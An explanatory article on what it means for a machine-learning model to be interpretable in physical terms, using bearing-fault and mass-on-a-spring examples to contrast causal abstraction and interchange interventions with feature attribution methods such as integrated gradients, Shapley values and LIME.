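# Interpreting machine-learning predictions in physical terms, and how this differs from feature attribution

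## Background: a prediction, its inputs and the steps between them

Interpretability research studies how a trained machine-learning model arrives at its outputs. When the model works on physical data, such as the vibration of a machine, the path of a planet or the state of the atmosphere, "interpretable" can mean two things that are easy to confuse. It can mean that an analyst can tell which inputs influenced a given prediction, using methods called feature attribution. It can also mean that the steps inside the model match the physical mechanism of the system it predicts. This second property, physical interpretability, is much stronger, and a model that allows feature attribution may lack it.

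### A model and what it computes on the way

A trained model is a function with fitted parameters. Write *x* for an input, *θ* for the list of parameters (often millions of numbers) and *f<sub>θ</sub>(x)* for the output. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, give the standard account of training: from *N* examples, each an input *x<sub>i</sub>* with its right answer *y<sub>i</sub>*, a computer searches for the *θ* that makes the average error

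(1/*N*) Σ *L*(*f<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>)*, *y<sub>i</sub>*)

as small as possible, where the loss *L* is a penalty for the gap between output and answer. After that the parameters stay fixed and the function turns any new input into a prediction. Nothing in the formula concerns the route from *x* to the output. Any parameters that bring the average down will do.

In a neural network, that route is a long chain of simple steps. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes nodes arranged in layers, where each node takes numbers from the layer before, weights them, transforms the result and passes it on. The numbers computed between input and output are called activations. In the simplest design, the activations of the first layer are *h* = *σ*(*Wx* + *b*), where *W* and *b* are part of *θ* and *σ* is a fixed non-linear function. Anyone running the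 network on a computer can read and change every activation. But the activations aren't labelled with physical quantities such as temperature or shaft speed, and there may be no single activation that corresponds to either.

### A crack, a knock and a hum

A physical mechanism consists of the quantities in a system, and the causal laws linking them, that produce the system's behaviour. In a rolling bearing, for example, balls roll between an inner ring, which turns with the shaft, and an outer ring, which usually stands still. Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023) explain in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* that if the outer ring is cracked, each ball strikes the crack as it passes and makes the bearing and the parts around it vibrate. A vibration sensor therefore picks up a periodic knock, whose rate depends on the speed of the shaft and the geometry of the bearing. These links are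 causal, so running the shaft faster brings the knocks closer together, and replacing the cracked ring stops them.

Suppose engineers train a network to distinguish cracked bearings from healthy ones by their vibration. They recorded all the cracked bearings on one test rig, whose motor gives off a faint, steady hum, and all the healthy ones on a quiet rig. The network outputs "outer-ring crack" for nearly every cracked bearing and hardly ever for a healthy one. It could equally be responding to the knock caused by the cracks or to the motor's hum.

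Engineers usually check a model on a test set, which consists of recordings from the same collection that they kept out of training. This check cannot show whether the model relies on the knock or the hum, because every recording in the collection has both sounds or neither. A rule based on the knock and a rule based on the hum would therefore give the same answer for every recording and have the same test accuracy, however many recordings are tested. The two rules give different answers only for recordings that have one sound without the other.

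| Recording | Knock | Hum | Rule that goes by the knock | Rule that goes by the hum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked bearing, humming rig | yes | yes | crack | crack |
| Healthy bearing, quiet rig | no | no | healthy | healthy |
| Cracked bearing, quiet factory machine | yes | no | crack | healthy |
| Healthy bearing, humming factory machine | no | yes | healthy | crack |

The collection contains only the first two rows. The third row is a fault that the model missed on the kind of machine it was bought for.

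A pattern like the hum, which predicts well in the training data but is not part of the physical mechanism, is called a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) popularised the term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, where they apply it to decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under changed conditions. They trained a small network to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to use location instead of shape. They also describe a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans but had learned to identify the hospital very accurately, for instance from a metal token on the scan.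 This helped it predict pneumonia because hospitals differ in how common the disease is among their patients. Geirhos and colleagues grant that in their toy example, which rule counts as "intended" depends on the observer. A physical system leaves less room for choice, since the crack causes the knock and not the hum, regardless of what the engineers intended.

The hum example is invented, but Vieira and colleagues warn that if all the fault recordings in a data set carry some interference that the healthy ones lack, a model may classify by the interference. Most of their work concerns a related shortcut, the individual signature of each bearing. In a synthetic experiment they gave every sample 51 numbers: three that shift by 1.5 if the bearing is faulty, and 48 that each mark one particular bearing with a shift of 8, all with random noise of variance 1. Averaging the three fault numbers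 and classifying a bearing as faulty if the average exceeds 0.75 gives the right answer 90.3 per cent of the time, the best a model can do with only the fault information. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, scored higher than this on fresh samples from bearings in its training set, which it could do only by recognising the bearings. A small decision tree scored lower than logistic regression on those samples but higher on unseen bearings, provided the training set held at least four bearings.

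Real recordings show the same thing, with some qualifications. Using a well-known data set from Case Western Reserve University, Vieira and colleagues kept each trained network fixed and changed only the test recordings. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is 50 per cent for guessing and 100 for perfect separation. The networks scored 100 per cent on the bearings they had trained on, running under a different motor load, and about 63 on other bearings. This is an extreme case, as each network had trained on only three recordings. The unfamiliar bearings also had faults of a different size, so the fall cannot be attributed to bearing identity alone. On a more varied set from the University of Ottawa, the gap was only about three points. Still, of 18 papers from 2025 that Vieira and colleagues examined, 17 had split their recordings at random or by operating condition, and one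 did not state its method. Nearly all reported scores of 98 per cent or more, which a network could reach either by detecting faults or by recognising familiar bearings.

Experiments by Decker and colleagues show how changes in the machine affect fault detection. They trained three networks of different design on healthy bearings and on bearings with artificial damage, all at 1,500 revolutions per minute. Each network detected more than 99 per cent of the faults in the training data, so those results gave an engineer no reason to prefer one to another. On bearings with genuine wear at the same speed, the networks detected 96, 81 and 64 per cent of the faults. At 900 revolutions per minute, the figures were 58, 52 and 46 per cent.

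*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), a study of models that agree in familiar conditions and disagree outside them, concludes that accuracy on familiar data is not a reliable guide for choosing the model that will do best out-of-distribution, meaning outside the range of conditions that the training data cover. It also warns that a model can perform well in new conditions by accident. A network that predicts correctly on one new machine therefore may not be using the knock. Two models may even agree on every input and compute the answer differently, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks. Telling such models apart requires looking at the steps between input and output.

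### Three tools

Feature attribution methods, such as saliency maps and Shapley values, give each input a score for its share in a prediction. For a quarter-second recording of 16,000 measurements, they return 16,000 scores, and the high ones may cluster at the moments when a ball strikes the crack. But the hum is also present at those moments, so the scores may not show which of the two sounds mattered. Barez and colleagues note that attribution identifies the inputs that matter for a prediction without necessarily showing how the model processes them.

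A linear probe is a linear fit that tests whether a quantity can be read from a network's activations. The method goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). An engineer could run the bearing network on a thousand recordings with known knock rates, save the activations *h* of one layer, and fit weights *w* and a constant *c* so that *w*·*h* + *c* approximates the knock rate. If the same weights and constant also give the right rate for recordings left out of the fit, that layer carries the knock rate. This doesn't show that the network uses the knock rate, because a layer can carry a quantity that no later step uses.

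To test whether a network uses the information in an activation, researchers change the activation while the model runs and observe the output. In the bearing example, they would feed in a recording of a cracked bearing and, partway through the computation, replace the activations that carry the knock rate with those from a healthy bearing. If the network no longer reports a crack, the report depended on those activations. If it still reports one, it had another route to that output, perhaps through the hum. Barez and colleagues use intervention to distinguish causal evidence from description, but they caution that an intervention may reveal only one of several routes that together produce a behaviour.

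A quantity that a model uses may be an artefact of the sensor or of the simulation behind its training data, so these methods do not by themselves establish any physics. Neubauer's lecture notes *Learning Physics from the Machines* (2026) therefore treat the output of every such method as a hypothesis. Before going from "the model uses this" to "this is physics", the student has to remove the quantity and see what is lost, vary it in controlled simulations, and try independent data.

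### Post-hoc and built-in, plausible and faithful

All three tools can be applied to a model that someone else has already trained. Interpretability obtained this way is called post-hoc. Interpretability designed into the model from the start is called built-in, or "intrinsic" in much of the literature. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen et al., 2024) describes these two approaches as the field's existing paradigms. A simple built-in approach for bearings is to compute a few meaningful numbers, including the strength of the vibration at the knock rates that theory predicts, and give them to a simple classifier. Vieira and colleagues tried this with a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. On unseen bearings in the Case Western data, the forest scored 85 per cent and their neural network 75. On the Ottawa data, the forest scored 86 per cent and the network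 93, so the interpretable design is not always less accurate.

It carries no guarantee either, because the forest's inputs also included general measures such as the overall strength of the vibration, which a loud enough hum would raise as surely as a crack would. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist that anyone who calls a model "inherently interpretable" must verify that claim by the same tests as a post-hoc explanation. Their paper is about language-processing models, but the argument applies here too.

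Those tests concern the difference between plausible and faithful explanations, which much of the later argument depends on. A plausible explanation looks right to an expert, whether or not it is true of the model, while a faithful one accurately describes how the model reached its output. A maintenance engineer who is shown a recording with every knock marked in red will probably agree with the marking, because she would have looked there herself. If the network relied on the hum instead, the explanation is plausible but not faithful. Her approval therefore can't establish that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from any test of faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

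They also exclude usefulness, using the example of a fictional system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with its help, since a sensible-looking explanation would signal a correct answer, but the highlights would have no connection with what the model computed. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still counts the proper measurement of faithfulness as an open problem, and it remains unsettled because current methods rest on different assumptions and can disagree about the same explanation.

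Some of the confusion comes from the word "interpretability". Researchers were examining what neural networks represent internally in the 1980s, well before the field had that name. The word later spread through papers with quite different aims. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed this literature and found that researchers wanted trust, causal insight, fairness, or confidence that a model would work in a new setting, and often called their models interpretable without defining the term. The properties they proposed fell into two broad groups, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency meant that a person could follow the whole calculation, understand each part of it, or at least understand the training procedure. Post-hoc explanations, such as captions, pictures and similar cases, may be informative without revealing how the model works.

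Lipton concluded that interpretability is "not a monolithic concept" and that anyone who claims it should first define it. Nine years later, Wetzel and colleagues still needed half a dozen distinctions to sort the word's uses in physics alone, including one between interpreting an algorithm and understanding the phenomenon it models. Calling the bearing network interpretable therefore means very little unless we specify whether an engineer can see which part of the recording mattered, or whether the network internally computes a knock rate on which its prediction depends.

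## What it means for a model to be interpretable in physical terms

An engineer who claims that a network detects a cracked bearing ring from its knocking is making three claims. The first is that some activations inside the network represent the knock rate. The second is that the steps from those activations to the diagnosis reflect how a cracked ring produces knocks. The third is that the diagnosis depends on those activations rather than on the bearing's hum. One of these claims may be true of a network while another is false, so a definition of physical interpretability has to list them separately.

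### Three conditions, and a mass on a spring

A model is physically interpretable, with respect to a given physical mechanism, if

1. groups of activations inside it correspond to physical quantities in the mechanism,
2. the steps by which it computes these quantities from one another correspond to the laws that link them, and
3. its output depends causally on those activations, so that changing them changes the output as the laws require.

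A mass on a spring is a simple example. If the spring has stiffness *k* and the mass *m* is displaced by *x* from its resting position, the mass accelerates at *a* = −(*k*/*m*)*x*, where the minus sign means "back towards rest". The ratio *k*/*m* is itself a physical quantity, since its square root is the rate, in radians per second, at which the mass oscillates. Suppose a network receives *k*, *m* and *x* and predicts *a*. It is interpretable in terms of this formula if some of its activations correspond to *k*/*m*, if it computes them from *k* and *m* by what amounts to division and then multiplies by *x*, and if its prediction depends on those activations.

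The terms "correspond" and "amounts to" are still imprecise. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops a theory that removes most of this imprecision. In this theory, a causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that determines its value from the values of the others. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its inputs, activations and outputs. The spring is another, with variables *k*, *m*, *x*, *r* and *a* and the functions *r* = *k*/*m* and *a* = −*rx*. Intervening on a variable means replacing its function with a constant and leaving all the other functions unchanged.

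Call the network *L* (low-level) and the spring model *H* (high-level). An analyst proposes a map between them. She sorts the network's variables into groups, one for each physical variable, with a remainder that she ignores, and gives each group a rule that turns its values into a value of the physical variable. Together the rules make up a function *τ* from states of the network to states of the spring. They also determine which physical intervention *ω*(*i*) corresponds to an intervention *i* on the activations. The spring model is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention that the map covers,

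*τ*(Solve(*L<sub>i</sub>*)) = Solve(*H<sub>ω(i)</sub>*),

where *L<sub>i</sub>* is the network under the intervention and "Solve" gives the values that all its variables then take. The analyst can change the activations, run the network and translate the result. Or she can translate the change and work out the result from the spring equations. Both ways must lead to the same physical state.

This equation contains all three conditions. The map *τ* supplies the physical quantities. The two sides must agree on *k*/*m* as well as on *a*, so the intermediate steps must follow the laws. Since *i* includes changes to the activations for *k*/*m* alone, the output must depend on those activations.

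### Swapping one quantity between two runs

The analyst can't write "*k*/*m* = 4" directly into the network, because she doesn't know in advance which activation values represent 4. Geiger and colleagues instead use interchange interventions, which insert activation values from another run of the same network.

In a run with *k* = 9, *m* = 1 and *x* = 0.5, *k*/*m* is 9 and the network correctly outputs −4.5. In a donor run with *k* = 8, *m* = 2 and *x* = 0.3, *k*/*m* is 4 and the output is −1.2. The analyst repeats the original run, but partway through she overwrites the activations for *k*/*m* with those from the donor run. *k*/*m* is now 4 while *x* is still 0.5, so the spring equations give *a* = −4 × 0.5 = −2. A physically interpretable network must therefore output −2, a value it produced in neither run.

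The donor run needs a displacement other than 0.5. If its displacement were also 0.5, its own output would be −2, and a network whose copied activations already held the final acceleration would pass. The table shows how four networks that predict the acceleration perfectly on every ordinary input would respond.

| How the network arrives at the acceleration | Original run | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
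| Computes *k*/*m*, then multiplies by −*x* | −4.5 | −2 |
| Computes −*kx*, then divides by *m*; holds *k*/*m* as well, unused | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| Holds the finished acceleration in the copied activations | −4.5 | −1.2 |
| Averages two routes, only one of which goes through *k*/*m* | −4.5 | −3.25 |

A linear probe could read *k*/*m* from the network that never uses it. The swap exposes the difference.

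Computing −*kx* first is also physical, however. That product is the force of the spring (Hooke's law), and force divided by mass is acceleration (Newton's second law). A network that computes it first may well pass a test against a mechanism whose intermediate quantity is force. The force in the donor run is −8 × 0.3 = −2.4, and dividing it by the original mass of 1 should give −2.4. Many physicists would prefer this account, because the force is what accelerates the mass. So a claim of physical interpretability is incomplete without a named mechanism. The analyst should name it before the test, since otherwise she can pick whichever mechanism fits the results.

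Geiger and colleagues also work through a case small enough to check exhaustively. The input is two pairs of shapes, drawn from three kinds, and the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious procedure compares the shapes within each pair and then compares the two results. The researchers set a network's weights by hand so that four activations carry the result for the first pair and another four carry the result for the second. There are 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 ways to combine an original run with a donor run, and 531,441 ways to combine it with two donors, one for each result. The network and the procedure agreed in every case.

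When they trained a network on this task instead, they could not tell from its weights whether it followed the procedure. They found the match only after rotating a layer's activations into new coordinates, each a weighted sum of the old ones. Similarly, in the spring example, *k*/*m* might equal, say, 0.6*h*<sub>1</sub> + 0.8*h*<sub>2</sub>, while neither activation means anything by itself.

Trained networks rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes research on large networks as aiming for approximate causal abstraction. Geiger and colleagues grade the match by choosing a measure of distance between the two sides, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average. An output of −2.03 after the swap would then count as a small error instead of a failure. But the choice of distribution and statistic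 affects the result. A network that uses *k*/*m* for stiff springs and memorised answers for soft ones will score well if the analyst seldom swaps in a soft spring. Some versions of the theory use the largest distance instead of an average, which would expose the problem as soon as the tests included one soft spring.

The theory also allows the high-level model to be any procedure, even one that is physically wrong. If the bearing network bases its predictions on the hum, the rule "hum, therefore crack" is a correct abstraction of it and will hold under every swap. That explanation is faithful to the network, but it doesn't describe how bearings fail. Physical interpretability therefore also requires the high-level model to match the machine, which engineers have to establish by experiments on bearings.

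Unlike in the spring example, a network that diagnoses a fault works from effect to cause. The crack causes the knock, but the network starts from the vibration and infers the crack. The sensible high-level model is therefore the inference an engineer would draw from the physical laws. The engineer would find the knock rate in the recording, use the shaft speed and geometry to calculate the rate a cracked outer ring would produce, and compare the two.

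### Structure and scientific content

Physicists have proposed their own definitions, which differ from others in use. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) call a model interpretable to the extent that people can understand or approximate its inner workings and how it reaches its output. They call it explainable to the extent that people can map this interpretation onto existing knowledge in the relevant science. Interpretability in this sense concerns the model's structure and does not depend on whether the model is right. Newton's law of gravity is just as interpretable with a wrong value for the gravitational constant *G*, because its form stays the same.

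Many models are interpretable in this sense without being explainable. A researcher can display the filters of an image-processing network and describe the patterns they respond to, yet be unable to relate those patterns to anything in physics. According to Gambhir and colleagues, a model cannot in general be explainable without being interpretable, because one has to identify a component of the model before relating it to domain knowledge. They test this on a calculation in the theory of the strong nuclear force that involves nearly impossible integrals. Nobody can follow the whole calculation, but physicists can see how the result scales with the strength of the force, and this partial interpretation lets them explain the result by the underlying theory.

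The argument seems logically right, because nobody can say that a group of activations stands for *k*/*m* without having picked out the group. It is less convincing as a description of how people work. An analyst who uses causal abstraction starts with the physical hypothesis and searches for activations that fit it, and so identifies structure and content together.

Physical interpretability is closest to what Gambhir and colleagues call explainability, but it also requires the output to depend on the identified quantities. Their definition doesn't explicitly require this, though they warn that a network may represent a quantity without using it. They also regard both properties as depending partly on the user, who decides what counts as understandable. Under the three conditions, the user chooses only the mechanism, the map and the tolerated error, and experiments on the network then determine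 whether the conditions are met.

Wetzel and colleagues define interpreting a model as translating what it has learned into language that people understand. Two of their distinctions help classify the three conditions. The first is between mechanistic interpretation, which concerns the operations inside the model, and functional interpretation, which concerns the overall relation of input to output. The second is between local interpretation, of a single prediction, and global interpretation, of what the model has learned in general. A claim of physical interpretability is mechanistic. It is also normally global, because a law should hold for more than one prediction.

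Their emphasis on human language also reveals a gap in the formal definition. Wetzel and colleagues observe that even when researchers know which features of the world a model tracks and what each part contributes, the features may still look inscrutable or gerrymandered. The equation above allows *τ* to be a formula too complicated for anyone to understand, so a network could satisfy the definition and still be unintelligible. In practice, analysts therefore have to use only fairly simple maps, which is advisable anyway because the map provably need not be unique.

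In *Beyond Explainability*, the physicists Cybinski and Dawid instead use "explainability" for the post-hoc analysis of a trained model and "interpretable" for models designed from the start with meaningful parts. They prefer interpretable models, partly because the disorder in physical data can act like adversarial noise (disturbances that cause a network to make errors) and mislead the methods meant to explain the network. Their "explainability" thus refers to the timing of the analysis, whereas another paper uses "explainable" to refer to scientific content.

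### Accuracy, consistency, names and training

People often cite other properties of a model as evidence that it follows the physics. The spring shows why they fall short.

A model can be accurate without having the right physical structure. Gambhir and colleagues give the extreme case of a look-up table of the training data, which fits those data perfectly and predicts nothing else. A table that listed the acceleration for closely spaced values of *k*, *m* and *x*, and interpolated between them, could be as accurate as desired within its range without ever computing *k*/*m*. In causal abstraction, as Geiger and colleagues point out, the swap test checks only accuracy when the original run and the donor run have the same input, because the swap then changes nothing. A model can also have the right structure and the wrong numbers, as when Newton's law with an incorrect *G* still predicts stable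 orbits.

Physical consistency concerns outputs only. A spring pulls as hard to the left as to the right, so reversing the sign of *x* should reverse the sign of the acceleration. Take any function *g* at all, however absurd, and define

*f*(*k*, *m*, *x*) = ½[*g*(*k*, *m*, *x*) − *g*(*k*, *m*, −*x*)].

This *f* obeys the symmetry exactly, so an engineer learns nothing about what *g* computes by checking that the predictions obey it. Guaranteed symmetries are still valuable because they rule out a class of wrong answers in advance. Gambhir and colleagues consider models with such guarantees more explainable than ordinary networks, but add that the flexible networks inside them may need further analysis.

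Physically named inputs are even weaker evidence that a model is interpretable in physical terms, because the names describe only what the engineer puts in. The look-up table has columns for stiffness, mass and displacement, and every network in the table of swaps above takes the same inputs.

Engineers can also use physics in training by adding a penalty to the loss for breaking a known law. For the spring, the law is *ma* + *kx* = 0, so if the network predicts *â*, the natural penalty is (*mâ* + *kx*)². Since *kx* = −*ma*, where *a* is the true acceleration, the penalty equals *m*²(*â* − *a*)², which is the squared prediction error multiplied by *m*². Training on the law is therefore almost the same here as training on the right answers. In harder problems the penalty does add information, because engineers can evaluate it where they have no measurements. But it still constrains only the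 prediction, which the network can compute in any way.

### A formula nobody can derive, and a copy of a simulator

The definition gives less comfortable results for some models that physicists use every day. Galaxies sit inside halos, large clumps of dark matter, and cosmologists describe how the density of a halo falls with distance *r* from its centre by short formulas such as

*ρ*(*r*) = *ρ<sub>s</sub>* / [(*r*/*r<sub>s</sub>*)(1 + *r*/*r<sub>s</sub>*)²].

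A halo's density falls roughly as 1/*r* near the centre and as 1/*r*³ far out, and *r<sub>s</sub>* marks the distance where the falloff changes from one to the other. Anyone with school algebra can see what each parameter does. But cosmologists calibrate such formulas on simulations, and Gambhir and colleagues report that nobody can explain where the specific shape comes from or why it recurs across halos. They class these profiles as interpretable but not fully explained.

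The three conditions lead to the same conclusion. A network that evaluated this formula step by step would be fully transparent but still not physically interpretable, because physicists know of no causal process that follows those steps. The gap is in cosmological knowledge, and further analysis of the network could not fill it. Kepler's description of planetary orbits similarly lacked a causal explanation until Newton identified the force behind the orbits.

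The definition calls for causal laws but does not require that anyone derive them from deeper ones. Otherwise it would disqualify all of physics, since no one can derive the masses of the elementary particles, and *G* is a measured number. Newton's law qualifies because it determines what happens under an intervention. For example, doubling one of the masses doubles the force. The halo formula summarises where matter has ended up, and does not by itself determine what would happen if someone added more. Some models lie in between, matching the mechanism in some of their quantities and not in others. For example, particle physicists' models of how quarks turn into observable particles combine physical principles with fitted parameters.

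Surrogates, which are models trained to reproduce the results of a slower physical simulator, are harder to classify. Physicists use them where running the simulator thousands of times would take too long. Gambhir and colleagues argue that a surrogate can be a black box and still be explainable, provided its users understand its range of validity and its failures in terms of the physics it imitates. They argue that much of the explanation comes with the simulator, and that careful tests in limiting cases can supply the rest.

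By the three conditions, the surrogate does not inherit the simulator's interpretability. Suppose a simulator of the spring computes the force at each instant and moves the mass accordingly. A surrogate trained on its results may go straight from the starting position to the final one without computing the force. The simulator's mechanism explains why the training data look as they do, but the surrogate may have reproduced them in a different way. The tests that Gambhir and colleagues recommend yield what Wetzel and colleagues would call a functional interpretation.

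The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems to. As long as the simulator is available, users can check the surrogate against it wherever they have doubts, and they may not need to know how the surrogate works. Knowing this becomes important when they use the surrogate in conditions that nobody has simulated, or on real measurements that depart from the simulator's assumptions.

### Physics that nobody knows yet

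The most serious objection to the definition concerns a model that is right for reasons nobody recognises. Its activations might represent a quantity that no physicist has defined, which the model combines with others by a law no one has written down. If physical interpretability meant a match with *known* mechanisms, this model would not count as interpretable, while a less accurate model built on textbook physics would.

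Gambhir and colleagues illustrate the problem with a physicist of Newton's time who applies symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits the data, to measurements of gravity. For the potential energy of two masses *M* and *m* at distance *r*, the search returns

*V*(*r*) = −*GMm*/*r* + *α*/*r*³.

The extra term could mean that the search had allowed too complicated a formula, that the physicist should trust the model less, or that Newton's theory was incomplete. We now know that general relativity adds a term of this form for an orbiting planet, which makes Mercury's orbit slowly turn. It would have been a mistake to rate the model lower because it departed from known physics.

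According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, thinks that computers will probably soon produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand. He considers this unacceptable, because the aim of physics is to understand everything from first principles, and calls it the "dystopia of future science". Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* ("AI designs experiments that no human understands any more") describes an early case, an improved design for a gravitational-wave detector that works for reasons nobody understands. Such a design need not involve any new law, though, since people may know all the laws that govern a device and still not see why a particular arrangement of lasers and mirrors is better.

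One reply is that a physical mechanism does not have to be known, since it produces a system's behaviour whether or not anyone has discovered it. On this view, the formula with the extra term matched the mechanism at least in part in Newton's day, but physicists could not yet show it. Explainability as Gambhir and colleagues use the term, by contrast, relates a model to existing knowledge, so the same formula would have been unexplained in 1700 and explained after Einstein. They accept this because they hold that all scientific knowledge has meaning only in relation to other knowledge.

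The reply implies that a model can be interpretable when no living person can interpret it, which is odd, and an engineer cannot rely on a match that nobody can demonstrate. It would be clearer to ask separately whether a model matches the mechanism and whether anyone has shown that it does. A model that uses unknown physics may match the mechanism even though nobody has shown this yet. Such a model has not failed, because nobody can yet test it for a match.

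Krenn's more practical answer is that tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, could break an incomprehensible solution into manageable pieces. This is easy with the formula above, where one can subtract the Newtonian term and study what is left. In a network, swaps of the familiar quantities would work only approximately, and the pattern of the remaining error might indicate where the unfamiliar physics comes in. But new physics may not take the form of an extra term. General relativity replaced the gravitational force with the curvature of space and time, so someone who searched a relativistic model for forces could be badly misled.

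Analysts would also have to find the new quantity before they could test for it. Wetzel and colleagues write that it is usually easy to check whether a network has learned a concept that researchers already have in mind, but usually very difficult to find a new one without any initial idea. Causal abstraction is a method of checking, because it compares the network with a high-level model that someone has to think of first. Once they have, they can test that model on the physical system without using the network, as astronomers can test an *α*/*r*³ term against orbits. Gambhir and colleagues advise deciding before looking when a surprising result would count as a failure of the model, a bug or a discovery, because otherwise researchers can rationalise the result however they like.

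Perhaps people could learn the unfamiliar concepts. Newsroom America describes an experiment in which Been Kim of Google DeepMind had chess grandmasters study ideas from the chess program AlphaZero by solving board positions, without verbal explanation. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested some explicit grasp of the ideas, although it was hard to judge how complete that grasp was. Science has no obvious counterpart to chess puzzles, and a physicist who could use a concept but not explain it to colleagues would probably not be satisfied.

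So far the objection rests more on expectation than on cases. Gambhir and colleagues ask whether explainable AI has itself explained anything new in high-energy physics, and answer "not yet". That may not last. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90 per cent of a set of unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take someone at the top of the field about a day. The physicists who supplied the problems could check the answers against their own solutions, but they could check a result that no human had derived only against nature. Successful predictions in new conditions would be good evidence that the model was right, but they would not explain the result. As Wetzel and colleagues remark, even an oracle that predicted everything perfectly would leave scientists asking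 why.

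## What feature attribution measures, and what it cannot show

When physically sensible inputs receive high attribution scores, physicists and engineers often take this as a sign that the model has learned the physics. Whether the scores support that conclusion depends on how attribution methods calculate them.

### Dividing six newtons between a mass and an acceleration

By Newton's second law, a model that predicts the force needed to give a mass *x*<sub>1</sub> an acceleration *x*<sub>2</sub> should compute *f* = *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>. Accelerating 2 kilograms at 3 metres per second squared, for example, requires 6 newtons.

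The simplest method, gradient saliency, scores each input by the slope of the output at that point, ∂*f*/∂*x<sub>i</sub>*. For images, researchers display the slopes as a saliency map, with the steepest slopes shown brightest. Here the mass scores 3, because one extra gram raises the force by 0.003 newtons, and the acceleration scores 2. These scores are rates in different units and need not add up to the output. Multiplying each slope by its input, called input × gradient, gives 6 and 6, which add up to twice the force.

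A slope can also be zero for an input that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the slope is zero, although the output of 1 is due entirely to *x*. Their own method, integrated gradients, avoids this by comparing the input with a baseline *x′* and averaging the slopes along the straight line between the two:

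IG<sub>*i*</sub> = (*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x′<sub>i</sub>*) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> (∂*f*/∂*x<sub>i</sub>*)(*x′* + *α*(*x* − *x′*)) d*α*.

With the baseline (0, 0), the line runs through the points (2*α*, 3*α*). The slope for the mass is 3*α* at each point and averages 1.5, so the mass's score is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The slope for the acceleration averages 1, so the acceleration's score is 3 × 1 = 3. The scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*), a property called completeness.

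Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. The method moves the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in output that each input makes. If *v*(*S*) is the output when only the inputs in the set *S* have their actual values, and *d* is the number of inputs, then

*φ<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

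where the sum runs over all sets *S* without input *i*. Two inputs have only two orders. If the mass comes first, the force stays at 2 × 0 = 0 and the acceleration then adds all 6 newtons. If the acceleration comes first, the mass adds all 6. Each input therefore averages 3. The number of sets doubles with every input, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond about 20. SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley methods, mostly relies on approximations.

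LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on them and fits a linear model to the outputs, using its coefficients as the scores. If the copies switch the mass and the acceleration on or off, and all four combinations count equally, the best fit again gives 3 to each, with a constant of −1.5. With both switched on, this linear model predicts 4.5 newtons instead of 6, because adding separate terms for mass and acceleration cannot reproduce their product.

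Grad-CAM applies to image networks that slide small filters across a picture. Each filter *k* in the last such layer produces a map *A<sup>k</sup>* of where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the slope of the output *y* over the *Z* positions in the map and uses the averages as weights:

*w<sub>k</sub>* = (1/*Z*) Σ<sub>*ij*</sub> ∂*y*/∂*A<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub>*, heat map = max(0, Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w<sub>k</sub>A<sup>k</sup>*).

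Engineers can use it on vibration data by first turning the recording into a picture.

| Method | Mass (2 kg) | Acceleration (3 m/s²) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | no meaning |
| Input × gradient | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley, baseline (2, 0) | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The last row differs because its baseline already has the full mass, so only the acceleration changes. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in a network that estimates global mean temperature from a map of a year's temperatures. Against a baseline of 0 °C, the tropics and subtropics get most of the credit for the predicted 15.4 °C. Against the climate of 1850–1880, the land and the mid-latitude oceans stand out instead. Each set of scores is correct for its baseline.

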